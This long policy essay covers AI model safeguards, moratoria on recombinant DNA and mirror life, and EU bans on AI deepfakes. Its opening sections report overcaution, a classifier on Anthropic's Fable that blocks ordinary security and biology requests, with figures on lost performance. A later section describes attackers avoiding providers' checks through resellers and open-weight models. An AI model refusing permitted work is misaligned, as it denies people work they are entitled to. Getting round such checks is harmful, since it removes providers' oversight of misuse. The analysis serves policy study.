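Security researchers complained about Fable within days of its release. *Дослідники з кібербезпеки незадоволені обмеженнями у Fable від Anthropic* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of TechCrunch reporting, quotes two of them. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM said that Fable rejected anything even indirectly connected with security, including a request to read a blog post. Matt Suiche said that a programmer who asked for secure code would end up with the weaker model, because the safeguard seemed to react to keywords. If the filter discourages people from asking for secure code, it helps attackers.

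These are anecdotes from irritated experts, but Anthropic's own figures support them. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 were also the same model, so any difference in their scores must come from the safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 percentage points lower than Mythos on Terminal-Bench, which tests work that an AI does by typing commands into a computer. The tasks had nothing to do with hacking, as paddo notes.

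The newer version seems to do less of this. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, including 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If these two subjects account for nearly all the blocks, about three-quarters of the earlier ones concerned security. On a related test of scientific work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, so the safeguards lower performance very little there. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. A classifier can block less because it has become more accurate or more lenient, and outsiders have to rely on the company's account of which happened.

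Defenders with access to Mythos have benefited a good deal. Tolomia (2026) reports in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* that the Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that by Mozilla's measures Mythos 5.2 found roughly twice as much in the Firefox browser as the previous version had.

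The same results suggest how much other defenders are missing. Anthropic tested whether its models could rediscover 1,829 known weaknesses. Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of them, about 150 more than Opus 5.5, which found 81.3% with its safeguards off. Ordinary customers are worse off than this comparison implies, because their blocked requests go to the older Opus 4.8. One security firm told Anthropic that every other leading model it had tried missed one in six of the confirmed bugs that Mythos found. Most of these figures come from Anthropic, which has a product to sell, but there is little reason to doubt that the best model finds more weaknesses.

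Vetted access is meant to limit *D*, the damage to defence in the break-even sum. It probably does so for Mozilla. It helps less for a volunteer who maintains a widely used program alone and has no organisation to apply through, although that program may be just as important to an attacker.

Biologists were worse off at launch, when Anthropic blocked almost all biology questions in Fable 5, including ones from patients who wanted to understand a laboratory result. It said the alternative was to delay the model for everyone by weeks or months. In August it cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%, but virology, toxicology and molecular design were still off-limits. Anthropic said Fable was not usable for professional biology or drug development. Its *Claude accelerates protein design* presents results from the Mythos and Opus models and acknowledges that the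 company blocked life-science research in its most capable model.

Since then it has opened a verification programme for life scientists. For some work, the loss may have been small even before that. In a test of designing proteins to bind a target, Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1% and Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%. A chemist who needed Fable's stronger general reasoning to interpret a toxicology result may have lost much more. Counts of blocked requests don't show how many experiments were slowed or never happened, and no one seems to have measured this.

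### Open models and resold access

On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in cyberattacks that used AI. Attackers were combining software designed for testing defences with cheap open models or commercial models accessed through illegal resellers. The most prominent of these tools, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

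This is what the displacement argument predicts. The leading companies screen requests for help with hacking, check who gets their strongest models and close the accounts of people who misuse them. An open-weight model comes with none of these controls once someone has downloaded it. A reseller puts another person's name on the account, so the company doesn't know who the customer is and can only ban the reseller. (Resale gets around identity checks better than it gets around screening. A request that arrives through a reseller still meets the same classifier, unless the account belongs to a vetted user.)

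But the attackers might have made the same choice if the companies had restricted nothing. Automated attacks use many tokens because the software tries one target after another and most attempts fail. At Fable 5.2's list price of $8 per million tokens in and $40 per million out, a campaign that sent a billion tokens and got back 100 million would cost $12,000. Honest businesses also choose cheap models for bulk work, and attackers can buy stolen access as well. The NCSC mentioned the open models and the resellers as reasons attackers' costs had fallen.

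Evidence about prices could help to separate the two explanations. Buyers who pay more than the official price for resold access are presumably doing so to avoid the checks, while those who pay less may just want a bargain. It would also help to know whether these attackers left the big companies' models when the safeguards tightened. Without such evidence, the NCSC's report is consistent with displacement but doesn't establish it.

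The report is also weak evidence about the most dangerous capabilities. According to the NCSC, the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. Keeping Mythos from the public could hardly have prevented such attacks. It was meant to stop people from finding new weaknesses on a large scale and exploiting them. If the attackers would otherwise have had Mythos, pushing them onto weaker models made them less dangerous, and *m* in the break-even sum was below 1.

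That benefit lasts only as long as the weaker models stay weaker. In June, Anthropic expected systems as capable as its restricted one to become widely available within six to 12 months, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*. Six months have now passed. Other models had already caught up on lesser capabilities. When the US government restricted Fable over weaknesses that Amazon's researchers had got it to find, Anthropic replied that several other models could find the same ones, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an interest in making this argument because it wanted the restriction lifted. If it was right, the June controls took a tool away from law-abiding users and left attackers with several substitutes. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised the same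 concern at the time.

A lead of six months or a year is worth having if defenders use it. The Glasswing partners used theirs to find 10,000 flaws, which they can repair before attackers get a comparable model. A lead is much less useful in biology, because nobody can fix the human immune system's weaknesses in that time.

Users displaced to open models are harder to monitor, however capable those models are. Anthropic could act in the five biology cases because the scientists were using its model and it could see what they asked. If they had been using an open-weight model on their own computers, nobody would have known. This is an argument for passing a blocked request to a weaker model instead of refusing it outright, since a user who gets a tolerable answer has less reason to switch to a model that no one monitors.

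## Scientists' own moratoria: recombinant DNA and mirror life

Anthropic's limits on Mythos mostly restrict other people. But in 1974 a group of biologists asked for a halt to recombinant DNA experiments that they and their colleagues wanted to do, and everyone complied. Fifty years later, 38 scientists, including some who had been working towards creating "mirror" organisms, called for a ban on creating them. Nobody can make such an organism yet, so the ban would cover something that doesn't exist, as a ban on superintelligence would.

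### The halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, making what is called recombinant DNA. They soon put frog DNA into *E. coli*, and the bacterium copied it along with its own. Invention & Technology's *The Dna Dilemma* describes *E. coli* as perhaps the best-understood species, one that biologists had grown for decades without exceptional precautions. But nobody knew what it might do if it carried genes from a tumour virus.

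The National Academy of Sciences asked Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, to lead a study group that included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, who had helped to invent the technique. In July 1974 the group published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science*. According to TIME's *Doomsday*, the group asked researchers to stop experiments that used animal tumour viruses or made bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. The halt would last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them.

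Many scientists protested. Even so, the halt was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, which calls it the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science. (American physicists stopped publishing on fission in 1940, but they went on with the experiments.)

The terms probably made it easy to comply. The halt covered only some recombinant DNA work, and the conference met in February 1975, seven months after the letter appeared, so nobody had to give up a career. The technique was also new, so probably few laboratories could use it, and some of its inventors had asked for the halt. A biologist who ignored them would presumably have had to face them or their friends when next applying for a public grant. The NSA's voluntary review of cryptography papers also worked while the field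 was small.

About 150 scientists and several lawyers attended the conference at Asilomar in California. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) quotes the historian Luis Campos, who thinks people remember the meeting too fondly and calls it "incredibly messy and human". Nobel laureates argued on both sides. Campos says the scientists began drafting guidelines only after the lawyers mentioned liability and laboratory leaks.

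In June 1976 NIH issued rules that sorted experiments by risk and matched them to levels of laboratory security. A graded rule is easier to relax than a halt, because officials can move one kind of experiment down a level without reconsidering the rules for all the others. NIH's guidelines have lasted half a century. In August 2026 the agency proposed replacing them with a policy that would cover all biohazards but, according to NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), remove "red tape for low-risk research".

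Campos complains that technical discussion dominated at Asilomar and that nobody talked about the people the technology would affect. The scientists were in effect deciding what risks their neighbours would run. Containment also couldn't prevent the use of weapons, because while a sealed laboratory stops a toxic bacterium from escaping by accident, a government could make one there and release it later.

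### Why a mirror bacterium might be dangerous

Many molecules come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Living things almost always use only one form of each, building their DNA from "right-handed" units and their proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror bacterium would have the opposite form of every such molecule. Because all its parts would be reversed, they would still fit together, and by itself it would work as well as the original. Evolution could not produce one, because it changes organisms a little at a time and a single reversed part would not fit the others.

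Mirror organisms could endanger ordinary life because immune cells recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, and a receptor that fits one form may not fit its mirror image. Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, since the body can make antibodies against almost any shape. But other cells must first detect the invader, cut up its proteins and show the pieces to the cells that organise the response. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) cites experiments in which mirror proteins resisted this cutting and did not reliably trigger antibodies. The body might therefore never get the signal to make them.

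Bacteria regularly enter the body through small breaks in the skin and gut, and a healthy immune system clears them. If it failed to clear mirror bacteria, they could multiply. They would not need to be adapted to a particular host, so the same strain might infect people, livestock and crops.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill a large share of ordinary bacteria. A phage reproduces by getting a bacterium to copy its genes, which a mirror bacterium's machinery could not read. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 scientists, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist normal phages.

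A mirror bacterium might still starve, because much of its food would have the wrong form. But some common nutrients are symmetrical, and *E. coli* can grow on such nutrients alone. Scientists could also add genes for digesting ordinary glucose.

### How the people building it changed their minds

In 1992, after a team reported the first mirror-image protein, chemists at Purdue University pointed out that mirror organisms would be immune to attack by normal life. Few people took this seriously because the organisms seemed so remote. In 2019 about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest projects for the US National Science Foundation, and they were enthusiastic about mirror bacteria. John Glass, who was there, recalls that the room contained no immunologist or infectious-disease specialist. The foundation then awarded about $4 million to design, build and "safely deploy"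 mirror cells, according to Ireland (2026), in *Danger in the mirror*. (Asimov Press' *The Dangers of Mirrored Life* puts the grant at $3 million.)

The doubts came from outside the field. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, had money from the foundation Open Philanthropy to study biological risks, and in February 2022 he described his worries to David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford. Relman consulted ecologists and immunologists, hoping one of them would find a mistake. During 2023 and 2024, a growing group asked experts to refute the claim. Kate Adamala, who had shared the 2019 grant, told Ornes that she was embarrassed not to have raised the risk first.

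The group published its warning in December 2024, along with a 299-page technical report. The warning deserves more weight because some of its authors were giving up their own research. But the 38 authors are not a random sample of biologists, since experts who remained unconvinced are unlikely to have signed.

Adamala and colleagues wrote that nobody should create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They did not trust safeguards such as making a mirror bacterium depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories, because the bacterium might evolve to survive without it, and someone else could fairly easily engineer the dependence away. They thought mirror antibiotics or mirror phages could protect only a fraction of what was at risk, because nobody could spread them through every forest and ocean. They also saw little to gain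 from creating mirror bacteria, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without them.

### Who has agreed to stop

Several American funders, including the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, have refused to pay for work aimed at mirror life. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse. By February 2026, no major scientific body had declared a moratorium, which disappointed Paul-Enguerrand Fady, a biosecurity expert at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London. He thought it should be uncontroversial to rule out research that leads directly to mirror life.

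The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, a brief from March 2026, calls the risks of mirror molecules low and those of self-replicating mirror life extraordinarily high, and recommends that countries agree on red lines early. The strongest measure so far is a footnote in the U.S. Government's July 2026 policy on dangerous pathogens, which includes creating mirror organisms in the research the government will not fund. The footnote mentions only whole organisms, and the policy's gaps for computational and privately funded work apply here too. 虎嗅网 reported that no government had passed a law against mirror-life research as of September.

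Mirror life did not exist as of November 2026. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that it could be 10 to 30 years away, and *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that nobody is known to be building it.

Scientists have given up much less by holding off on mirror life than Berg's colleagues did in the 1974 halt. Berg's colleagues could have started their experiments that week, whereas nobody today can make a mirror bacterium. Compliance now is therefore weak evidence that a ban would hold once someone could make one. Still, a ban is easier to agree on before any company has a product to defend.

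### The scientists who are not convinced

Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China, makes mirror-image molecules, which could be used in longer-lasting drugs because the body's enzymes break them down slowly. He says that creating a mirror organism is far beyond present-day science, and he wants people to distinguish such an organism from the molecules. In *Should research on mirror-image molecular biology be stopped?* (Zhu, 2025), he calls for an effort to bridge the two camps. Sven Klussmann, a biochemist and drug-company founder quoted in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies*, accepts that the risks deserve thought but warns against restricting research too early. Both have an interest in the work continuing, though they may also know best what would be lost under a ban.

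Others doubt the danger itself. Andy Ellington of the University of Texas at Austin told Ornes that mirror life was "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity. The materials scientist Richard Robinson says in *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) that nobody knows whether mirror bacteria would be viable or competitive outside tightly controlled conditions.

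The claim that mirror bacteria would evade immune systems also faces a specific objection. Sugars called glycans, which coat many cells, already occur in both mirror-image forms, and immune systems can recognise both. Fady, who wants mirror life banned, concedes that the evidence on immune evasion is less certain than the evidence on antibiotics, where computer simulations suggest that few existing drugs would work. Szostak's certainty about phages therefore doesn't extend to the rest of the argument, and the claim that mirror bacteria would kill people depends mainly on immune evasion.

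Scientists at a workshop in September 2025 disagreed widely about how the immune system would respond to mirror organisms and whether those organisms could survive in nature. One participant thought it was too early to choose measures for reducing the risk, according to the National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

### Studying a thing in order to forbid it

The most informative experiment for resolving these disagreements would be to make a mirror bacterium and see whether an animal's immune system killed it. Adamala and colleagues would accept compelling evidence of safety, but they oppose the experiment most likely to provide it. A critic could fairly say that this makes the ban almost impossible to overturn.

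Researchers can, however, test parts of the argument separately. For example, they could expose human immune cells to mirror-image fragments of a bacterium, because the fragments cannot reproduce. Fady's centre has listed questions that can be studied this way and offers grants for answering them. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience's *Gap consolidation of the mirror life evidence base* addresses the underlying problem, which is that policymakers need evidence but some ways of getting it could bring the threat closer.

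Invented numbers can illustrate how much such tests could settle. Suppose a catastrophe requires mirror bacteria to find enough food, escape the immune system, escape their other enemies, and spread faster than people can respond. If these four events are independent and each has a 50% chance, the chance of all four is 0.5^4, or about 6%. If tests on fragments lowered the estimated chance of immune escape to 10%, the total would fall to 0.5^3 × 0.1, or about 1%. A 1% chance of worldwide disaster is still far too high to accept for a bacterium with few uses, so safe experiments are unlikely to justify making the organism. They matter more for deciding how much useful related research to give up.

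Defensive research can also make mirror bacteria easier to build. A laboratory developing a phage that kills them, for instance, might want a long stretch of mirror DNA and mirror enzymes to copy it, which someone building the bacteria would also want. Adamala and colleagues want work on detection and countermeasures done openly and internationally, and they support it only if it produces no key precursors. Some countermeasures may therefore have to stay at the design stage.

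Even deciding where research should stop requires listing the steps that lead to a mirror cell, and anyone who wants to build one can use that list. The 2024 technical report covers feasibility as well as risks. Bostrom would call this an attention hazard, since the report drew attention to a general idea that had been public since 1992. Its authors reduced the hazard somewhat by consulting experts privately for two years and briefing governments before publication. If the experts had refuted the claim of danger, it would not have been publicized.

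Publishing the warning about mirror life was probably right. The people closest to making a mirror cell were grant-funded researchers who did not know it might be dangerous, and a warning could stop them only if they heard it. Anyone the publicity attracted would still have to wait for major technical advances. There is no sign yet that the warning has drawn newcomers to the subject, though they would have good reason to keep quiet.

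### Why RAND rejects secrecy

*A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), from the American policy research institute RAND, concludes that it would be "infeasible and destabilizing" for governments to handle the subject in secret. The materials are available worldwide, and scientists in many countries have the skills to use them. Secrecy also breeds mistrust and miscalculation. A rival that discovers a secret American programme on mirror bacteria cannot tell whether it is meant for defence or for making a weapon, and may start its own programme as a precaution.

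Mirror life differs from the codebreaking research of 2026 because a government gains a great deal by being the only one able to read other people's messages, whereas a mirror bacterium would also endanger the country that made it. If the warning is correct, no state has a reason to be the first to make one, and a ban needs less enforcement once every capable state believes the warning. Openness helps to persuade them, so Kalra and colleagues want the United States to begin with shared risk assessments with China. They also want it to promise never to build mirror life, even if it suspects others of doing so. The United States would give up little by promising this, since a second mirror bacterium would not protect anyone from the first.

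This reasoning fails with people who think the danger is exaggerated or believe they could control the organism as a weapon, and Kalra and colleagues list both as possible motives. Describing the risk in a way that makes mirror life sound like a powerful weapon could encourage the second belief. *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (Parker, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) recommends using analogies carefully, among other things.

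### Where the line could go

Nearly everyone in the debate would stop before creating a complete mirror organism, but they disagree about how much earlier to stop. The main proposed stopping points involve the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

| Stopping point | Reason to stop there | What scientists would lose |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome made from scratch | Halts progress towards mirror life earliest | Knowledge of how cells make proteins |
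| A mirror ribosome | Everyone would know if someone had crossed the line | A possible cheaper way to make mirror drugs |
| A full set of mirror genes or proteins | Blocks the last major components | Little work on single molecules |
| A mirror organism | Prevents the danger itself | Very little |

Chemists now have to make mirror proteins without the machinery that cells use. A mirror ribosome could make them far more efficiently, including, in principle, the proteins for more mirror ribosomes. Adamala sees it as the natural place to stop because she thinks the remaining steps to a mirror cell would be fairly straightforward. Zhu wants to develop it for medicines and sees a large gap between a ribosome and a living cell. Ellington has doubts about the danger, but said at the 2025 workshop that a mirror ribosome might be a red line. Fady would rather nobody made one, but could accept its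 use outside cells if no one ever put it into a synthetic cell.

That compromise relies on everyone keeping the promise. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues for stopping early on the assumption that somebody will break the rules. People who want to cause mass death cannot now do the long, expensive foundational research, but if respectable laboratories do it and publish it, only the last steps remain. This is a strong reason to stop at the mirror ribosome, but a weaker one to stop at the ordinary ribosome, which many biologists want for purposes unrelated to mirror life and which is still a major technical challenge.

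In *A New Social Compact to Grapple with 'Mirror Life'*, Gillum, Daemmrich and Vogel prefer "evidence gates", milestones fixed in advance at which everyone stops to reassess. Low-risk research would continue in the meantime, with restrictions on anything that can replicate itself. Slides from a National Academies workshop similarly treat the mirror ribosome as a point at which to pause for further analysis. They compare it to the barriers in human gene editing, which still allowed treatments for sickle cell disease.

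Kalra and colleagues doubt that rules that adapt as the science advances can offer much protection, because there are few reliable warning signs and it may already be too late to act once an experiment first succeeds. Pausing work at the mirror ribosome would partly address this concern, since the pause would begin before any mirror organism existed. But it would have to last until the reassessment was finished, even if a drug company was waiting to proceed.

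## Laws that ban particular AI uses and capabilities

Campaigners against mirror life want to stop it before anyone can make it, but legislators have mostly banned AI practices that people were already engaged in. The best-known example is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which lists forbidden practices and took effect on February 2, 2025, well before most of the Act's other rules.

### The list in Article 5

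The original list has eight entries. With some exceptions, it forbids using AI to:

1. manipulate people with subliminal or deceptive techniques that cause significant harm;
2. exploit someone's age, disability or poverty with the same result;
3. score people on their social behaviour and treat them unfairly because of the score;
4. predict from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime;
5. build face-recognition databases by scraping pictures indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras;
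6. infer people's emotions at work or in schools;
7. infer traits such as race, political opinions or sexual orientation from biometric data;
8. identify people in public places in real time for the police.

For all but the last entry, the Act also forbids selling a system for the purpose.

An employer may still use emotion recognition for medical or safety reasons. Police may scan a crowd for a missing person, an imminent attacker or a suspect in a serious crime, normally with permission from a court or an independent authority. The Act doesn't apply to purely military or national security systems. Schwab and colleagues class 90% of the EU's prohibitions as conditional, so few of them are red lines in the strict sense.

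A company that breaks Article 5 can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two. The EU extended this rule to somewhat larger companies in July 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas.

Authorities have been able to impose these fines since August 2025, but none seems to have announced one by early December 2026. Companies may have dropped the banned practices, or authorities may not have looked hard for violations. Schwab and colleagues found nine dedicated AI regulators in the jurisdictions they studied, including the EU's AI Office, but no law or guideline that explicitly required any of them to monitor for breaches of a prohibition.

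### The ban on sexual images of real people

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexualised pictures of real women and children. X blamed the users' prompts, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Sexualized images on X*. European authorities quickly opened investigations under online platform and data protection laws, Tech Policy Press reports. But those laws dealt with deepfakes only indirectly. Michael McNamara, one of the European Parliament's lead negotiators, told Euronews (2026) that people saw "a lacuna in the law".

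In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a bill to simplify the AI Act. The bill did not mention deepfakes, but in March 2026 the Parliament and the member states' governments each added a ban. The final law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adds two bans to Article 5 of the AI Act, both of which have applied since December 2, 2026. One covers AI systems that make realistic sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The other covers systems that make child sexual abuse material.

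Legislators chose not to ban the capability itself, and the regulation's preamble states that developers may go on building it. A ban would have affected nearly every good image model, because a model that can edit photographs and has learned human anatomy can probably undress someone in a picture. Users break the law only if they use a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material. A company that puts a system on the market breaks it if the system is intended for this, or if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from the system without "significant technical modification" and the company has no adequate safeguards.

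An ordinary photo editor with good filters is therefore legal even if its model could turn a photo of anyone into a nude image, but offering the same model on a website without filters is illegal. The regulation's suggested safeguards include the data filtering, refusals and output screening that AI companies already apply to requests about biology and hacking.

This is a sensible compromise between banning a use and banning a capability. Regulators can test a product before it has harmed anyone, while medical illustrators and consenting adults can keep their tools. The compromise works less well for open-weight models, whose output the developer can't screen. People also adapt these models with small add-on files, which may each teach a general model to draw one particular person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found that such add-ons made up 80% of the "Celebrity" models on Civitai, a popular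 site for sharing image models. The regulation doesn't define "significant technical modification", but if loading an add-on counts as one, the maker of the general model is probably not responsible for the result.

The United States and Britain have concentrated on the pictures. Both require platforms to remove them within 48 hours, whereas the EU sets no fixed deadline (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, *Targeted and Ignored*, 2026). Removal begins only after someone, usually the victim, has found the picture. Shultz and colleagues searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, including 46 women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight of the 50 were shown in pictures still online. For another 22, a page with the member's biography or portrait linked to a tool for making such pictures.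 The British government also planned to ban the tools by the end of 2026, according to The Next Web, a technology news site.

### Why most bans concern uses

Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found 90 bans on AI uses, 24 on capabilities and 13 on outcomes. About half of the bans on uses are legally binding, compared with only a fifth of the bans on capabilities. The United Arab Emirates, Australia and India account for 19 of the 24 capability bans, and they mostly rely on guidance about what developers "should" do.

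Legislators have practical reasons to ban uses rather than capabilities. A person whose face appears in a pornographic video can complain, and the police and courts already know how to handle complaints. Schwab and colleagues found the most prohibitions in subjects where they could be added to existing criminal or online-safety law. A capability ban requires someone to decide how capable a model may be and to test whether models exceed that limit. None of the jurisdictions in the study has a developer of the most advanced models, so the companies they would need to inspect are abroad.

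As a result, the bans barely cover the most dangerous capabilities. Schwab and colleagues found one prohibition concerning chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and none concerning offensive hacking. For loss of control over an AI system, they found four approaches with no common threshold. Emirati ethics principles rule out AI that autonomously hurts or deceives people, and New South Wales wants limits on self-replication and a way to switch a system off. India wants a human to approve critical actions, and an EU code sets out when developers should not proceed.

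The gap is smaller than it looks in one respect. Breaking into someone's computer and making a biological weapon are already crimes in most countries, with or without AI, so a new ban on using AI for these purposes would add little. But nearly all these countries lack a rule to stop developers from releasing a model that could help someone do such things. The EU comes closest, because the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general models to test them for serious risks. Schwab and colleagues also left out national security rules, and they did not cover the United States or China, where companies build most of those models.

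Waiting to act until someone has used AI harmfully is more reasonable for some harms than for others. A fine for one deepfake comes too late for that victim but may deter the next offender. After an engineered epidemic, there may be no one left to deter, or investigators may be unable to identify who caused it.

How strictly a prohibition is worded is also a poor guide to its enforcement. Of the 39 absolute prohibitions in the mapping, 27 specify no way to detect a breach. Only about eight of all 127 prohibitions assign someone other than the regulated party to watch for breaches.

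Campaigners launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* at the United Nations in 2025 to fill some of these gaps. It called for a treaty by the end of 2026 with clear, verifiable limits and "robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people signed, including 15 winners of the Nobel Prize or the Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as did the Chinese AI company Z.ai. No such agreement existed in early December 2026.

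The campaign doesn't endorse any particular red line, but it gives examples of limits on uses and on the behaviour of AI systems. States have already renounced some of these uses. The United States and China have agreed not to let AI decide on a nuclear launch, and all 193 members of UNESCO have adopted a recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance, although some of them still carry out mass surveillance. Even the campaign's example on hacking would forbid the "uncontrolled release" of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure, so a company could still build such an agent and keep it. Vetted access like Anthropic's for Mythos might well satisfy that rule.

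Schwab and colleagues conclude that negotiators would find little national law to copy for the gravest risks. That makes the end-of-2026 deadline look optimistic. A treaty may still be possible, since states have sometimes agreed on international rules before adopting them at home.

### Studying a banned system

The AI Act exempts systems that scientists develop and use solely for research. The Commission says the Act also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system goes on the market. Wernick and Meding (2026) argue in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* that these exemptions protect much less than scientists assume.

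Their argument depends on what counts as putting a system on the market. The exemption for science covers a system that researchers put into service among themselves, but not supplying it to others, and under the Act supplying a system free of charge can still count as putting it on the market. Major machine-learning conferences encourage researchers to publish their code and models so that others can check the results. A scientist who follows this practice by uploading a model to a public site may therefore lose the exemption. The Act also applies to people outside Europe who offer their system in Europe.

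In 2021 the psychologist Michal Kosinski published a study of whether face recognition software could infer people's political views from their faces. The finding was useful to anyone worried about surveillance. A researcher could still do the same study in private, but publishing a working version of the software might now expose them to penalties under Article 5.

The legal risk to scientists is uncertain. The Act counts supply only if it happens "in the course of a commercial activity", and Wernick and Meding admit that the phrase's meaning is unclear. It may not cover a university that posts a model with a paper. Other lawyers think that the Act largely leaves research alone, and no regulator seems to have pursued a scientist. But the maximum fine is large enough to frighten a university's lawyers, as J. A. Meyer's letter about cryptography frightened Stanford's in 1977.

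There are good reasons to keep the exemption narrow. Wernick and Meding accept that an overly generous reading would weaken the rules for companies, because laboratories at Google and Meta do work that is hard to distinguish from academic science. A broad exemption would also let anyone release a banned tool by attaching a paper to it. Once a model that can digitally undress people is released, others can use it for that purpose, whatever the uploader intended.

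For most banned systems, a reasonable rule would protect building, testing and describing them, but let researchers share the working model only with colleagues who need it to check the result, which is again a form of vetted access. This would slow replication somewhat and make the model harder to get for people outside well-known institutions.

The 2026 regulation allows testers to check whether other people's systems can produce child sexual abuse material if national law gives the testers a defence. It has no equivalent provision for images of adults, but testers can use pictures of people who have consented.

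In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, Mantzarlis (2026) describes a test of ten "nudifier" websites, which digitally undress people in photographs. To avoid misusing a real person's photo, the testers uploaded a realistic picture of a woman or man who didn't exist. None of the sites rejected the picture because of its content, and six produced a nude image for free. A site's owner could still argue that the site would have blocked a photo of a real person who hadn't consented. Mantzarlis therefore suggests that regulators either get a full view of how the sites process pictures or set up legally protected tests using photographs donated by volunteers.

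### Where the deepfakes went

Sexual deepfakes are a good test of displacement because companies and governments have tried to suppress them for years. On the day the EU's ban began, nine of the ten most visited nudifier sites were still open to users in Germany and Italy. The one that had apparently gone was under Estonian law, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). This is the expected result if a ban mainly reaches people the authorities can find.

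One day is too short to judge a law. The sites had more than 38 million visits in October 2026, including 6.3 million from the EU, which gives a baseline for later comparisons. Since the EU provides only about a sixth of the traffic, an owner based elsewhere could block EU visitors and keep most of the business. A later fall in EU visits could partly reflect VPN use, because a German who uses a VPN looks like a visitor from another country.

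The fines may not deter these businesses much. *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated that the whole trade earned up to $36 million a year. If each site counts as a small company, the maximum fine is 7% of its turnover, or about $2.5 million for all of them together. Closing a site or cutting off its suppliers would hurt the business more.

The companies that supply nudifier sites are easier to find than the sites' owners. Of 85 sites that Mantzarlis reviewed in 2025, 62 used hosting or content delivery services from Amazon or Cloudflare, and 53 let customers sign in with a Google account. Shultz and colleagues want the law to require hosts, app stores and payment companies to check whom they serve. Benton (2026) reports in *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* that the Commission has taken a first step in this direction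 by asking Apple, Google and Meta how they keep the apps off their platforms. As with nuclear weapons, it may be easier to control the necessary materials and services than the knowledge.

Two events in 2025 allow longer-term comparisons. In May, MrDeepfakes, the best-known site for sexual deepfakes, shut down about a week after the US Congress passed its law on removing such images. Nobody has confirmed that the law was the reason. Around the same time, Civitai tightened its rules and then banned models of real people.

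*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) followed three other websites for a year around these events. Activity moved to them, with no sign of an overall slowdown. All three recorded more posting and more contributors in that year than MrDeepfakes had in seven. In five of seven comparisons, the sections for fake sexual images grew faster than other sections of the same site. MrDeepfakes itself had opened a week after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018.

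The models also moved to other sites. *Monet* (2026), a survey of image models made for harmful purposes, found that many appeared on CivArchive, a site with looser rules, immediately after Civitai announced stricter ones on April 23, 2025. CivArchive came to hold 8,318 of them, compared with 10,678 on Civitai. The number of new harmful models on Civitai barely fell, from 451 in April to 446 in May, but this count includes many kinds of harmful model, so it can't show whether models of real people became rarer. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) cites reports that about 5,000 deepfake models went to Hugging Face, a much larger site for sharing AI models, after Civitai's ban. Hugging Face prohibits sexual images made without consent, but The Next Web reports that only 3% of the tools the research group AI Forensics audited there moderated their own output.

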